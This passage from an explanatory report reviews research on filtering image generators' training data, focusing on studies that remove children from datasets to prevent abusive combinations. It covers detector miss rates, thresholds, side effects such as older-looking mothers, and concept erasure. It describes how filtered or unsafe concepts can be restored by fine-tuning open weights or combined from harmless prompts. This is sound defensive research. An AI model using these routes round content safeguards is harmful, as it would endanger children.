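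The evidence on how image generators handle very rare concepts consists mostly of examples. Three models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, often drew the wrong thing when asked for concepts from a list of the 290 rarest. For example, some of the pictures generated for the chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal bird, showed something else. More than two thirds of all the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets, so such failures could be common in ordinary use.

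### What else comes with a high count

A celebrity with 10,000 pictures on the web is probably shown from more angles, at more ages and in more settings than one with 100. The grid experiments suggest this variety would help with new combinations. Some of the 10,000 pictures may also be copies of the same photograph. Verma and colleagues cite earlier work showing that duplicates make a model more likely to reproduce a training image. Five hundred copies of one poster could therefore improve the model's likeness of a person without teaching it much about how that person looks in other situations.

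Captions add further uncertainty. Udandarao and colleagues found that the picture and caption shared no concepts in 14% of the pairs in LAION-Aesthetics, the collection they used to study image generators. The figure was 5% for LAION-400M and 36% for a collection of Flickr photographs. If captions describe rare things less accurately, a model learns less from each picture of them, and part of the apparent effect of the number of images is due to the captions.

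The effect of the text encoder is even harder to separate from that of the image data, because the encoder was trained on its own collection of web text and images, and concepts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Across four of the collections that Udandarao and colleagues studied, the correlations between concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. An actor who rarely appears in an image generator's training data is therefore likely to be rare in the text encoder's data as well. If the generator draws him badly, the count in its own training data may be only part of the reason.

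This matters for filtering because a concept made scarce by a filter differs from one that was always rare. If a developer removes all but 300 pictures of people in eyeglasses, a ready-made text encoder will still have learned what "eyeglasses" means from many other examples. The 300 remaining pictures may also come from 300 different settings. A model could learn much more from them than from 300 pictures of an obscure actor, so thresholds measured on naturally rare concepts may be too high to be a safe limit for the images left after filtering. Verma and colleagues saw a possible sign of the encoder's influence. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 share a text encoder and training data and have nearly the same thresholds, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different encoder and higher thresholds.

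Another possible reason for the higher thresholds is that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered out sexual content. If the filter also removed harmless pictures of celebrities, the model was trained on fewer of them than were counted in the full dataset, and the measured threshold would be higher than the true one.

### Concepts that rarely appear together

Counting single concepts cannot show how a model handles an unusual pair of common ones. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied this question for models that recognise what is in a picture. They counted how often pairs of words shared a caption in LAION-400M and compared this with what chance would predict:

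PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI). If one word appears in 1% of 400 million captions and another in 0.1%, they would appear together in 4,000 captions by chance. If they share 40,000 captions, the PMI is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3, and if they share only 400, it is about −2.3. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, a pair does not get a low value just because its words are rare.

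Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each meant to show an object from a standard list together with another concept, and tested whether a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M could name the listed object. Some of the pairs never shared a caption in the data. The model's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. This gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four models to 13.4 in the largest.

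Part of that gap could come from the image generator, FLUX.1-dev, which may have drawn unusual pairs less faithfully and so made them harder for CLIP to recognise. Qu and Xie inspected the pictures and found that they looked realistic even for pairs with low PMI. They also pasted a small picture of a second object onto real photographs, which largely avoids the problem. Accuracy still fell by up to 10 points when the two objects rarely appeared together in the captions. Further training on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point for new edited photographs, but made little difference for fully generated pictures.

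The most relevant observation for image generation comes from Qu and Xie, who note in passing that FLUX.1-dev could apparently draw many pairs of concepts that seldom or never share a caption in a large web dataset. This is only suggestive, because FLUX.1-dev may not have been trained on that dataset, and pictures can show two things together without the caption mentioning both.

The recognition results could matter for the detectors that developers use to filter data. If a detector has the same weakness as CLIP, it will miss a concept more often when the concept appears in an unusual combination. The images left after filtering would then include a disproportionate number of these combinations, which may be the most useful ones for learning that the concept can appear with anything. Qu and Xie did not test filters, so it is not yet known whether this happens in practice.

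### When one concept outnumbers the other

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) varied the training data directly, and trained text-to-image models of four sizes on a new collection of 31 million images with detailed new captions. The ability to combine concepts improved much more slowly once a model had more than 200 million weights. The paper concluded that beyond a certain model size, the distribution of concepts in the data matters more than the size of the model or the number of images.

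The evidence on the number of images comes from a much smaller test. The researchers chose two pairs of concepts that never appeared together in their data, piano with submarine and volcano with twins. They took a model that had seen none of these, trained it further on pictures of each concept for 20,000 steps, and asked it for 25 pictures of each pair. They then used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether both concepts were present and correctly related.

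| Pair | Images of the commoner concept | Images of the rarer concept | Successful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Five times as many images in the same proportions made no clear difference. The change from 16% to 20% is a single picture in a test of 25. But when the researchers balanced the datasets by discarding most images of the more common concept, without adding any, success rose from 10 pictures out of 50 across both pairs to 30 out of 50.

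The fixed length of training may explain why removing images of the second concept made the combination more likely. The rarer concept made up 1% of the unbalanced set of 15,150 images and half of the balanced set. Over the same 20,000 steps, the model saw each image of the rarer concept about 50 times as often in the balanced set. In a dataset of billions of images, removing one ingredient would barely change the share of the other, so a developer who filters out both has little reason to expect the combination to become more likely.

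The first row matters more for the critical number. After training on only 30 images of the rarer concept, the model combined it with the more common one in 4 of 25 pictures. Thirty images is far below the imitation thresholds and below the smallest number in the face experiment. However, the model had already learned from other images before it trained intensively on these 30, which makes it easier to learn from a few examples. It may also have seen related objects, such as ships, that made a submarine easier to learn.

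The training method affects the outcome too. The researchers multiplied the usual training error, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖², by a weight based on

|ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)|^0.8,

where ∅ is an empty caption. The weight is large wherever the network estimates the noise badly without help from the caption, as it tends to do for rare concepts. The model therefore learns more from the rare concepts in its data. With the same images and the same network, the success rate rose from 46% to 63% on an existing test of difficult combinations and from 44% to 57% on a test that the researchers designed themselves.

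Developers have good commercial reasons to adopt methods like this, because users want models that can draw unusual things. But a method that helps a model learn rare concepts would probably also help it learn harmful ones from the images that a filter missed. The number of missed images that is safe today may therefore become unsafe as training methods change.

The general conclusion about large models is based on limited evidence. The largest model had a billion weights, and the full dataset had 31 million images, far fewer than the 2.3 billion used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. The comparison of dataset sizes used at most about 15,000 images and only two pairs of concepts.

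### Models released after filtering

Some developers have released models trained on filtered data. These releases test filtering at a realistic scale, but none includes otherwise identical models trained with different numbers of unwanted images left in the data.

The clearest success is the model, mentioned earlier, that failed to draw people after its developers removed them from the training data. It was a smaller version of GLIDE (2022), an early text-to-image model from OpenAI. It may have failed partly because smaller models draw everything less well. It was also tested only with ordinary prompts, so it may still have been able to draw people.

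Stable Diffusion 2 is the less encouraging case because it could still produce sexual content after its training images were filtered. It may have learned from images that scored just below the filter's cut-off, or it may have combined features of milder images that the filter was not meant to catch. It is unclear from the release which happened. A better detector would help with the first problem, but the second would require removing a broader category of images.

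The contrast with GLIDE may partly reflect how clearly each category can be defined, since sexual content is hard to separate from art, medical images and swimwear. A few explicit pictures are also enough to show that a filter failed, whereas showing that one worked takes more than a few prompts that don't produce the filtered content.

Recent models combine harmless concepts into unsafe images. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with TwoHamsters, a set of about 20,000 prompts built around 51 pairs of individually harmless concepts. Models that followed prompts more faithfully tended to produce more unsafe combinations. FLUX.1 avoided the unsafe combinations in only 1.57% of cases, although some of them may have appeared in its training data.

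Developers' public statements add little about filtering by ingredient. Stability AI, for example, has a policy of keeping depictions of children apart from adult sexual content, but outsiders cannot tell from such a policy how many images of either kind remain in a dataset. To judge a filter, they would need to know which category the developer removed, what share of it the detector found in a test on labelled images, roughly how many images it missed, and how often the finished model still produced the combination.

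## Models trained from scratch on filtered data

To isolate the effect of a filter, researchers need two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Creţu and colleagues trained such pairs in a study presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They removed images of children from two web datasets, trained models on the filtered and original versions, and measured how much harder the filter made it to obtain a picture of a child wearing glasses. The glasses stood in for sexual content, which the researchers could not lawfully test. This experiment comes closest to the practical question of whether a filter that misses some images can still prevent a model from combining two concepts.

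### Difficulty as a number of attempts

Creţu and colleagues treat the problem as a game, an approach they take from cryptography. A user chooses a prompt, the model draws a picture, and the user wins if the picture shows the unwanted combination. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

Their measure of difficulty is the smallest number of attempts, n, that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If the success rate per attempt, r, is 50%, n is 5. At 10% it is 29, and at 1% it is 299. When r is small, n is close to 3/r.

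The researchers estimated r as an average over many prompts, so it applies to a user who picks among those prompts at random. It overstates the difficulty for anyone more selective.

To decide how many attempts would be enough to call a model safe, Creţu and colleagues suggest that the developer choose how long a determined user should have to keep trying, such as 20 years. At ten seconds per picture, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below one in 21 million. No ordinary test could confirm a rate that low. If a model failed 900 times out of 900, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that a user needs at least 900 attempts. As Creţu and colleagues also note, it is therefore much easier to show with this measure that a filter has failed than that it has worked.

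### What the detectors missed

The researchers first tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding images of children. Some estimate age from faces or bodies, and some ask a vision-language model about the image. Others use only the caption, which they search for listed words or give to a language model. The researchers counted anyone under 18 as a child, including people in drawings and people only partly in view, because a model might learn a child's shape from a painting and then generate it in the style of a photograph.

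The researchers took the test images from CC3M and LAION-Face, the two datasets they later used for training. CC3M contains web images with cleaned-up captions. LAION-Face contains web images in which a program detected a face, and its captions are much noisier. Annotators labelled 10,000 CC3M images of people and 2,000 LAION-Face images by hand. The table gives the method that found the most children in each category.

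| Dataset | What the detector used | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The combined methods flag an image if either part flags it, so they find more images of children but also raise more false alarms. The best method for CC3M included a search for strings of letters anywhere in the caption, and such a search for "brat" also flags every caption containing "celebration". The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the images showed children, so roughly three out of four removed images showed no child.

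The best method for LAION-Face took 7.5 seconds per image, so checking all 34 million images one at a time would have taken about eight years. Creţu and colleagues instead used the method that had worked best on CC3M. It found only 87.3% of the child images in LAION-Face and took nine days on eight high-end graphics processors.

They estimate that at least 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 518,776 in LAION-Face. The second figure is imprecise because the 87.3% detection rate behind it was measured on only 237 labelled images of children. The 95% confidence interval for that rate alone gives a range of about 350,000 to 690,000 remaining images.

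The real numbers could also be higher because of how the researchers tested the detectors. They left out the images on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest for a detector too. The vision-language model had also seen some of the CC3M test images in training. Excluding those images changed detection rates by no more than two to three percentage points, but even a difference that small matters, because a filter that finds 91% of the images instead of 94% leaves about 50% more of them in the data.

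### Filtered and unfiltered models compared

For each dataset, the researchers trained a Stable Diffusion 1 denoising network on the filtered images and another on all the images. Both networks started from the same weights and received their data in the same order. The researchers used a ready-made text encoder, which the filter did not affect.

At least three people recruited online then rated each generated picture on a seven-point scale, from very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses to very confident that it did. Any rating on the positive side counted as a success. The shares of the filtered data in this table are calculated from the study's other figures.

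| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Child images left after filtering | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Share of the filtered data | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Attempts needed, ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed, more deliberate prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

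The number of attempts is hard to interpret without a baseline. Koltermann, writing for the institute where Creţu works, reports up to 10 extra attempts, which implies that the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two. The unfiltered LAION-Face model probably needed a similar number, because raters were roughly equally confident about the pictures from both unfiltered models.

Two attempts correspond to a success rate of at least 78%, and 12 correspond to 22–24%. Removing 94% of the child images therefore cut the success rate to between a quarter and a third of its original level. If the rate had fallen in proportion to the number of images, users would have needed 50 to 60 attempts. The smaller drop fits the logarithmic trend that Udandarao and colleagues found in web-trained models, in which the first images of a concept contribute far more than later ones.

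The filter clearly affected individual pictures. After allowing for differences in style and quality, raters' confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses was 2.4 points lower for the filtered CC3M model and 2.1 points lower for LAION-Face. When the filtered models produced such a child, raters judged the child 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 years older on LAION-Face. More deliberate prompts reduced the age gap to about 6.5 years.

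The change in age makes the count of attempts harder to interpret. The successes have an average apparent age of about 15, so many are close to the limit of 18, where a child and a young adult can look alike. Some may be young-looking adults, whom a model can learn to draw from the adult photographs that any child filter leaves in place. Creţu and colleagues' game lets a developer add conditions such as apparent age, but the attempt figures count anyone raters took for a child. The filter would probably have looked more effective with a lower age limit.

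The results with ordinary prompts measure propensity. The more deliberate prompts come closer to measuring capability, but they still give only a lower limit on it. The two sets of results differed slightly here and far more in the face experiment, where the hair colour also changed between measurements.

Creţu and colleagues found that a user who downloads an open model's weights could restore the removed concept, even after perfect filtering. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones.

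Their test of perfect filtering also produced a more encouraging result. They chose a cartoon character who first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training, so they didn't have to find and remove every image of it. In about a hundred attempts, prompting alone never produced the character. Having no training images of something can therefore prevent ordinary users from generating it, at least when its appearance is so distinctive. The result is weaker evidence about children, because a model can approximate a child by drawing a younger-looking adult but has no similar way to approximate a particular cartoon character.

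### Playgrounds, women and mothers

Filtering out children also removes much of what appears alongside them. Creţu and colleagues first checked for damage using a standard measure that compares generated pictures with real ones. In six of eight comparisons, the filtered and unfiltered models did not differ significantly. The measure gives one score for a wide range of subjects, so it can easily miss changes in a few. The researchers therefore asked each model for 50 pictures of a playground, 50 of a woman and 50 of a mother.

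The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds. Raters' confidence that its pictures showed one fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant drop. The researchers suggest the models differed because every LAION-Face image contains a face, and the faces in a playground usually belong to children, so the filter removed most playgrounds too. More than half of the CC3M images contain no people, which probably left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

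After filtering, mothers looked 12.5 years older in the CC3M model's pictures and 8.8 years older in the LAION-Face model's. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and the babies disappeared after filtering. When asked for a mother, the filtered CC3M model was better than the unfiltered one at producing a recognisable adult woman, perhaps because it had learned from simpler pictures with fewer children. The filter had no significant effect on how well the models drew women or how old the women looked. But the filtered LAION-Face model was more likely to draw both women and mothers as paintings or dolls instead of photographs.

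Harmless images flagged by mistake could explain some of these effects, so the researchers trained two more models with filters that flagged fewer of them but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older, and women no longer looked more like paintings or dolls. On CC3M, however, mothers looked 13.6 years older, and the model drew significantly fewer playgrounds, unlike the model trained with the stricter filter.

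It is unclear why a filter that removes fewer harmless images would do more damage to generated images of playgrounds. Chance may be part of the reason, because Creţu and colleagues trained only one model with each filter on each dataset, and two models trained on the same data can differ noticeably. On CC3M, the shift in the age of mothers is better established than the playground results because it appeared with both filters.

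The researchers expect larger datasets to help models draw related things, such as playgrounds, because more images of them would survive the filter. They do not expect more data to correct changes in how a model represents people. If a filter removes pictures of young mothers more often than pictures of older ones, the remaining images will underrepresent young mothers however large the dataset is. A developer who checks only overall image quality could release such a model without noticing the skew.

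### The limits of the test

Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. They acknowledge that abuse material is more complex and that a model's ability to produce it may differ from its ability to draw a child wearing glasses. Their pictures contained faces, for example, and a more demanding proxy might cover other kinds of image. But such a proxy might require a larger training set, because a filter's effect can be measured only if the unfiltered model can draw the combination.

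The raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, even though this was only a harmless proxy. A sharp line between illegal and legal pictures will be no easier to draw. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that a defence should aim to stop a model from being useful to offenders, even if nobody can define success in absolute terms. They also tested the filter alone, so the study does not show how much it adds to the checks on prompts and pictures that a company can run when it offers a closed model.

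The training sets were far smaller than commercial ones, so the researchers expect filtering to be less effective in practice than in their experiments. At the same detection rate, a larger dataset leaves more images of children, and a model trained on more data usually generalises better. They see the drop from 12 attempts on CC3M to 9 on LAION-Face as confirmation. The comparison is weak because the datasets differ in more than size. All LAION-Face images contain faces, and its filter missed twice the share of child images. LAION-Face also had about 50 times as many residual images, yet its success rate was only 28–31%, compared with 22–24% for CC3M, which suggests that the number of residual images doesn't matter greatly in this range.

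### Composition or direct learning

Kale and colleagues cite this study alongside their own face experiment as evidence that models can combine concepts they have learned separately. Unlike the face experiment, this one had no step to keep the combination itself out of the training data. The filter missed some images of children, and some of those children may have worn glasses.

If 2% of the residual children wore glasses or sunglasses, CC3M would contain about 200 examples of the combination and LAION-Face about 10,000. The LAION-Face figure is far above Verma and colleagues' imitation thresholds. Those thresholds concern faces and artistic styles, but they make it plausible that the LAION-Face model learned the combination directly. The share among the missed images could be higher than 2% if glasses make a child harder for a detector to recognise.

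A quick check would be to count how many of the roughly 100 images of children that the detector missed in the labelled CC3M test set show glasses. A sample of that size could rule out that a large share do, but showing that the model combines the two concepts would take a new experiment. Eyeglasses are much easier to detect than age, so researchers could remove every picture of a person in glasses who might be under 25, then retrain the model. If it could still draw children in glasses as often, it would be unlikely to have learned this directly from pictures of them.

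A second filter, aimed at the combination itself, would help only if the model learns the combination directly from images that show it. Kale and colleagues describe how developers already filter out abuse material, by comparing training images with digital fingerprints of known material and running classifiers to find new material. The experiment had no equivalent step to remove children in glasses, so it may exaggerate the risk that remains when a developer uses both kinds of filter.

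### Why the study measures no critical number

The study by Creţu and colleagues cannot show that composition requires a critical number of training samples, although Kale and colleagues also cite it for that claim, together with the work of Okawa and colleagues. For children wearing glasses, Creţu and colleagues tested only one filtered model per dataset, so they never varied the number of residual images while keeping the rest of the data the same. They found that about 9,800 images of children were enough for frequent success, but did not find how small a number would have been too few.

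The study's result is compatible with every threshold other researchers have found, because all are at or below about 1,000 images. But the study provides some evidence that the threshold isn't a fixed share of the training data. Children made up only 0.6% of the filtered CC3M images, far less than the share of eyeglasses images at which propensity jumped in the face experiment.

Creţu and colleagues don't rule out a critical number. Citing Verma and colleagues, they write that better detectors may never find every child but might still remove enough images to make misuse through prompting alone impossible. They also suggest finding out which images of children contribute to the unwanted ability. A picture of a child far away in a crowd may contribute very little, in which case a detector could miss many such pictures without much harm.

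Searching for the threshold looks affordable at this scale. Each CC3M model took five days to train on four graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the cost Verma and colleagues estimated for a commercial-scale search. The detector is a greater obstacle than cost. Researchers could put detected images back into the data to test 20,000 or 50,000 residual images, but to test 1,000 or 100 they would first have to find thousands of images that their best method had missed. They could avoid this problem by filtering out glasses instead of children. Because glasses are easy to detect, researchers could set the number of residual images fairly precisely and still test the same combination.

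### Filtering in language models

Filtering has worked better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. They tested the models on harmless questions related to biological threats, which served as a proxy, much as glasses did for Creţu and colleagues.

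The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two question formats, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. The researchers then trained them further on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards only after training. They lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when a prompt supplied it.

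O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small fraction of documents and poorly for general tendencies, such as producing toxic language. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. Childhood is closer to a general category than a precise fact. Children share most of their visible features with adults, and those features stay in the data however well the filter works.

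The two studies also differ in which training data they filtered. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the text their models learned from. In their main experiment, Creţu and colleagues filtered only the data for the denoising network, so the text encoder could still connect "child" with related words such as "small" or "young", which may have helped the filtered models use the few images that remained.

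The image models seem to have recovered more easily because they had less to relearn. The biology test had about a thousand questions, and learning the answer to one helps little with the next. An image model has to learn only what one thing looks like, and can then draw on what it already knows about poses, lighting and backgrounds. The breadth of the concept and the text encoder can't fully explain the difference, because further training also restored the cartoon character, which is a very specific concept and was absent from all of the model's training data.

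The material for relearning is also harder to obtain in biology. O'Brien and colleagues note that the texts and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect a shortage of good data, more than of computing power, to hold back anyone who tries to restore the knowledge. They do not consider 10,000 training steps a large number in absolute terms, since a person who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. Images of everyday subjects are common and cheap, so filtering cannot give an open image model the protection that scarce data may give an open language model.

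## How clean a dataset would have to be

Kale and colleagues ask whether removing 99.9% of the images of a concept is enough. The answer depends partly on the size of the dataset. Such a filter leaves 100 images if the dataset held 100,000 images of the concept, and 100,000 if it held 100 million.

A rough answer comes from combining the image counts in the shape and face experiments with the numbers of child images in the two datasets that Creţu and colleagues filtered. The resulting detection rates are calculated from these counts, and none of the studies measured them. They assume that a number measured for eyeglasses or blue circles also applies to children, which nobody has tested.

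### From a threshold to a detection rate

If a dataset holds N images of a concept and a filter finds a share d of them, N(1 − d) residual images remain. To leave fewer than K images, the filter needs

d > 1 − K/N.

Creţu and colleagues estimate that CC3M held about 160,600 images of children and LAION-Face about 4.08 million. Suppose fewer than 1,000 of these images may remain in each dataset, because the face models' propensity had jumped by the time the count reached 1,000. The filter would then have to find 1 − 1,000/160,600, or 99.4%, of the child images in CC3M and 99.98% of those in LAION-Face. If fewer than 64 may remain, the smallest number in the face experiment, the required rates rise to about 99.96% and 99.998%.

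The actual filter found 93.9% of the images of children in CC3M and 87.3% of those in LAION-Face. To leave fewer than 1,000, it would have to miss about 1/10 as many in CC3M and 1/500 as many in LAION-Face. To leave fewer than 64, it would have to miss about 1/150 as many in CC3M and 1/8,000 as many in LAION-Face. A filter that found 99.9% would meet the 1,000-image limit in CC3M, where it would leave about 160, but not in the larger LAION-Face, where it would leave about 4,100. In a billion images with the same proportion of children as CC3M, it would leave about 70,000.

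Adding more detectors helps less if they tend to miss the same images. On LAION-Face, the best image-based method missed 13.9% of the children and the best caption-based method missed 32.5%. If their errors were independent, using both would miss 0.139 × 0.325, or 4.5%. Together they missed 7.6%, so these two methods do tend to fail on the same images.

Even a developer with a good enough filter would struggle to prove it. If a filter misses none of n labelled child images, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3/n of all child images. Confirming that it catches 99.98% would take around 12,000 labelled images of children with no misses, and confirming 99.998% would take about 190,000. Creţu and colleagues had 1,675 for CC3M and 237 for LAION-Face.

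### Count against share

The calculation changes if composition depends on a concept's share of the training data instead of its number of images. After filtering, children made up about 0.6% of CC3M and 2.1% of LAION-Face.

The next table gives the detection rate each reading would require. The calculation by share assumes the filter removes as many harmless images as the real one did.

| Limit taken from | CC3M, by count | LAION-Face, by count | CC3M, by share | LAION-Face, by share |
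|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 eyeglasses images, 20% of the data | 99.4% | 99.98% | No filter needed | No filter needed |
| 64 eyeglasses images, 1.6% of the data | 99.96% | 99.998% | 84% | 90% |
| 10 blue circles, 0.2% of the data | 99.994% | 99.9998% | 98% | 99% |

Existing detectors can meet the 1.6% limit when it is measured as a share of the dataset, but even the best fall far short of every limit measured as a number of images. The filter on CC3M met the 1.6% limit easily. The one on LAION-Face narrowly missed it, but a slower method that Creţu and colleagues tested would have passed. A developer could therefore use the same face experiment to argue either that current filters are good enough or that they are thousands of times too weak.

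Children made up only 0.6% of the filtered CC3M data, but the model trained on it still drew a child wearing glasses in more than a fifth of attempts. Staying below 1.6% therefore did not prevent the combination, as expected given that the face model had already combined its concepts in 9% of pictures at that share. The 20% figure is even less reliable as a limit, since children made up only 7% of CC3M and 12% of LAION-Face before filtering, and the unfiltered models still drew children in glasses without difficulty. Both the filtered and unfiltered models may have learned the combination directly from images of children in glasses, so these results don't disprove a share threshold for composition. They do show that a developer can't rely on 1.6% or 20% as a safe limit.

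The two datasets cannot show that the number of child images matters rather than their share, because LAION-Face is larger than CC3M and kept more child images, both in number and as a share. Other evidence is mixed. Verma and colleagues found similar imitation thresholds in datasets of very different sizes, which suggests that the number matters, at least for single faces and styles. In *Imbalance in Balance*, however, raising the rarer concept's share helped far more than adding images at the same share, although raising the share also meant that the model saw each image more often.

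The number of times a model trains on each image may be a third variable. The face models made 700 passes through their data, so they processed the 64 eyeglasses pictures about 45,000 times in total. A large model that made ten passes through a web dataset would process 64 residual images only 640 times. If repetition matters, a limit measured on small models could be too strict for large ones.

An experiment could separate these effects by placing 100 or 1,000 pictures containing eyeglasses in datasets of 100,000 and one million images. Placing 100 in the smaller dataset and 1,000 in the larger would keep their share the same, while placing 1,000 in each would keep their count the same. Researchers would need to run the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of passes through the data and once with equal numbers of training steps, because both can't stay constant as the dataset grows.

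### What the rates mean for a persistent user

The usefulness of a detection rate depends on the limit it is based on, and the jump in the face experiment is a weak basis for a limit. The formula for repeated attempts converts each measured success rate into the number of pictures a user would need to generate for a 95% chance of at least one success. The times assume ten seconds per picture.

| Eyeglasses images | What the rate measures | Rate | Attempts needed | Time |
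|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Propensity, blonde hair | 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | Propensity, blonde hair | 1.5% | 199 | 33 minutes |
| 64 | Capability, black hair | 9% | 32 | 5 minutes |
| 250 | Capability, black hair | 27% | 10 | Under 2 minutes |

The fifteenfold jump in propensity cuts the time needed to produce the combination from a working day to about half an hour. This matters to someone who is merely curious, but a model below the jump still produces the combination overnight. A sharp rise in the rate therefore does not by itself separate safe datasets from unsafe ones.

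Creţu and colleagues' example of a user who has to keep trying for 20 years is a much stricter standard, and it requires a success rate below about one in 21 million. Suppose the success rate fell in proportion to the number of residual images, starting from about 23% with the 9,800 in CC3M. A single remaining image would still give a rate of about one in 43,000, and a user would need about two weeks to succeed, so no filter that missed even one image could meet the standard. The actual rate fell more slowly than in proportion, at least over the range that the study covered.

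Partial filtering can therefore meet such a strict standard only if there is a threshold below which the model lacks the capability altogether. Park and colleagues could not bring out a combination by any method at early stages of training, which suggests that a model can lack the capability in this way. No experiment has yet found the number of images below which this happens.

### Whether partial filtering is worth doing

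The best argument for stopping short of perfection is that each further improvement wrongly flags more harmless images than the last. For every 1,000 images of people in CC3M, about 169 show a child. The detection rates in Creţu and colleagues' tests imply that the best image-based method would find 148 of these and wrongly flag 91 other images. The best combined method would find 158 and wrongly flag 291. Finding the extra ten images of children would therefore mean wrongly flagging 200 more harmless ones, and finding the rest would probably mean wrongly flagging even more.

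Creţu and colleagues also estimate that their most effective methods would take 10 to 476 years to label a dataset of about two billion images one at a time. Splitting the work among many computers would shorten this, but some commercial services limit how fast a customer can send requests. Creţu and colleagues think that, unless the technology improves, only companies that can pay for extremely expensive manual checks could do better.

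A partial filter still gives some protection. Users of the filtered models needed more attempts to get the unwanted combination, and the children in their pictures looked older. A lower success rate also means that users get the combination by accident less often. A company that runs a closed model, blocks most improper requests and checks its outputs might reasonably want a partial filter too, because it leaves those safeguards less to catch.

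Kale and colleagues argue that child safety needs strong guarantees because the output is illegal in most countries and can hurt specific children. One generated image can be enough to blackmail a child, so making offenders wait longer may not reduce the harm by much. Creţu and colleagues expect offenders to be highly motivated, and point out that an offender might wait days for an image if that seemed less risky than obtaining photographs of real abuse.

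Real abuse images should never be left in a dataset, even if there are too few for a model to learn to combine what they show with other concepts. Kale and colleagues advise AI providers to ask survivors how they view partial cleaning and the risk of re-victimisation. The argument for tolerating a few remaining images applies only to lawful pictures, such as ordinary photographs of children, whose presence harms nobody directly.

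On this evidence, partial filtering is a sensible extra measure for a closed model if the developer also checks for side effects like the ageing of mothers. It does not justify claiming that a model cannot produce the combination. The same filter offers much less protection for an open model, because the developer controls no further safeguards.

### Removing the combination after training

A developer can avoid searching billions of images by changing the finished model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. Researchers call this concept erasure or unlearning. Its appeal here is that it could in principle remove only the combination and keep both concepts, which a filter on the training data cannot do.

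An early attempt appears in the appendix to a paper on copyrighted characters and artists' styles. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, took Stable Diffusion and tried to remove "kids with guns" while keeping kids and guns. Their method trains the model to respond to a description of the unwanted target as it would to a harmless substitute, here "kids". In simplified form, it minimises

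‖Φ(xₜ, c, t) − Φ(xₜ, c*, t)‖,

where Φ is the network's estimate of the noise, c describes the substitute and c* describes the target. The noisy images xₜ come from pictures of the substitute, so the method needs no pictures of the target. That would be a great advantage for material that nobody may lawfully possess. To protect the ingredients, the researchers also trained the model on separate pictures of kids and of guns. In the main experiments, removing a single concept took about five minutes.

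Kumari and colleagues scored the results with CLIP. For prompts asking for kids with guns, the edited model's pictures were less similar to "guns" than the original model's (0.52, down from 0.60) and about as similar to "kids" (0.62, down from 0.63). They conclude that the removal succeeded. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary pictures of kids would score for "guns", and we can't tell from an average how often a gun still appeared. Their evidence that the edited model could still draw kids and guns separately consists of sample pictures.

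*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) focuses on removing combinations of concepts. Its main example is underage drinking, which a model can depict by combining kids with wine. Removing that pair is not enough, because the model can also depict underage drinking by combining boys with beer. The method therefore uses two language-model agents to list equivalent combinations, one proposing entries and the other checking them. Removing single concepts poses a similar problem. Nie and colleagues note that a model made to forget Superman might still depict him by combining a man, blue tights and a red cape.

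The second step changes the model's weights. For a combination m made of ingredients c₁ to cₖ, the training program minimises

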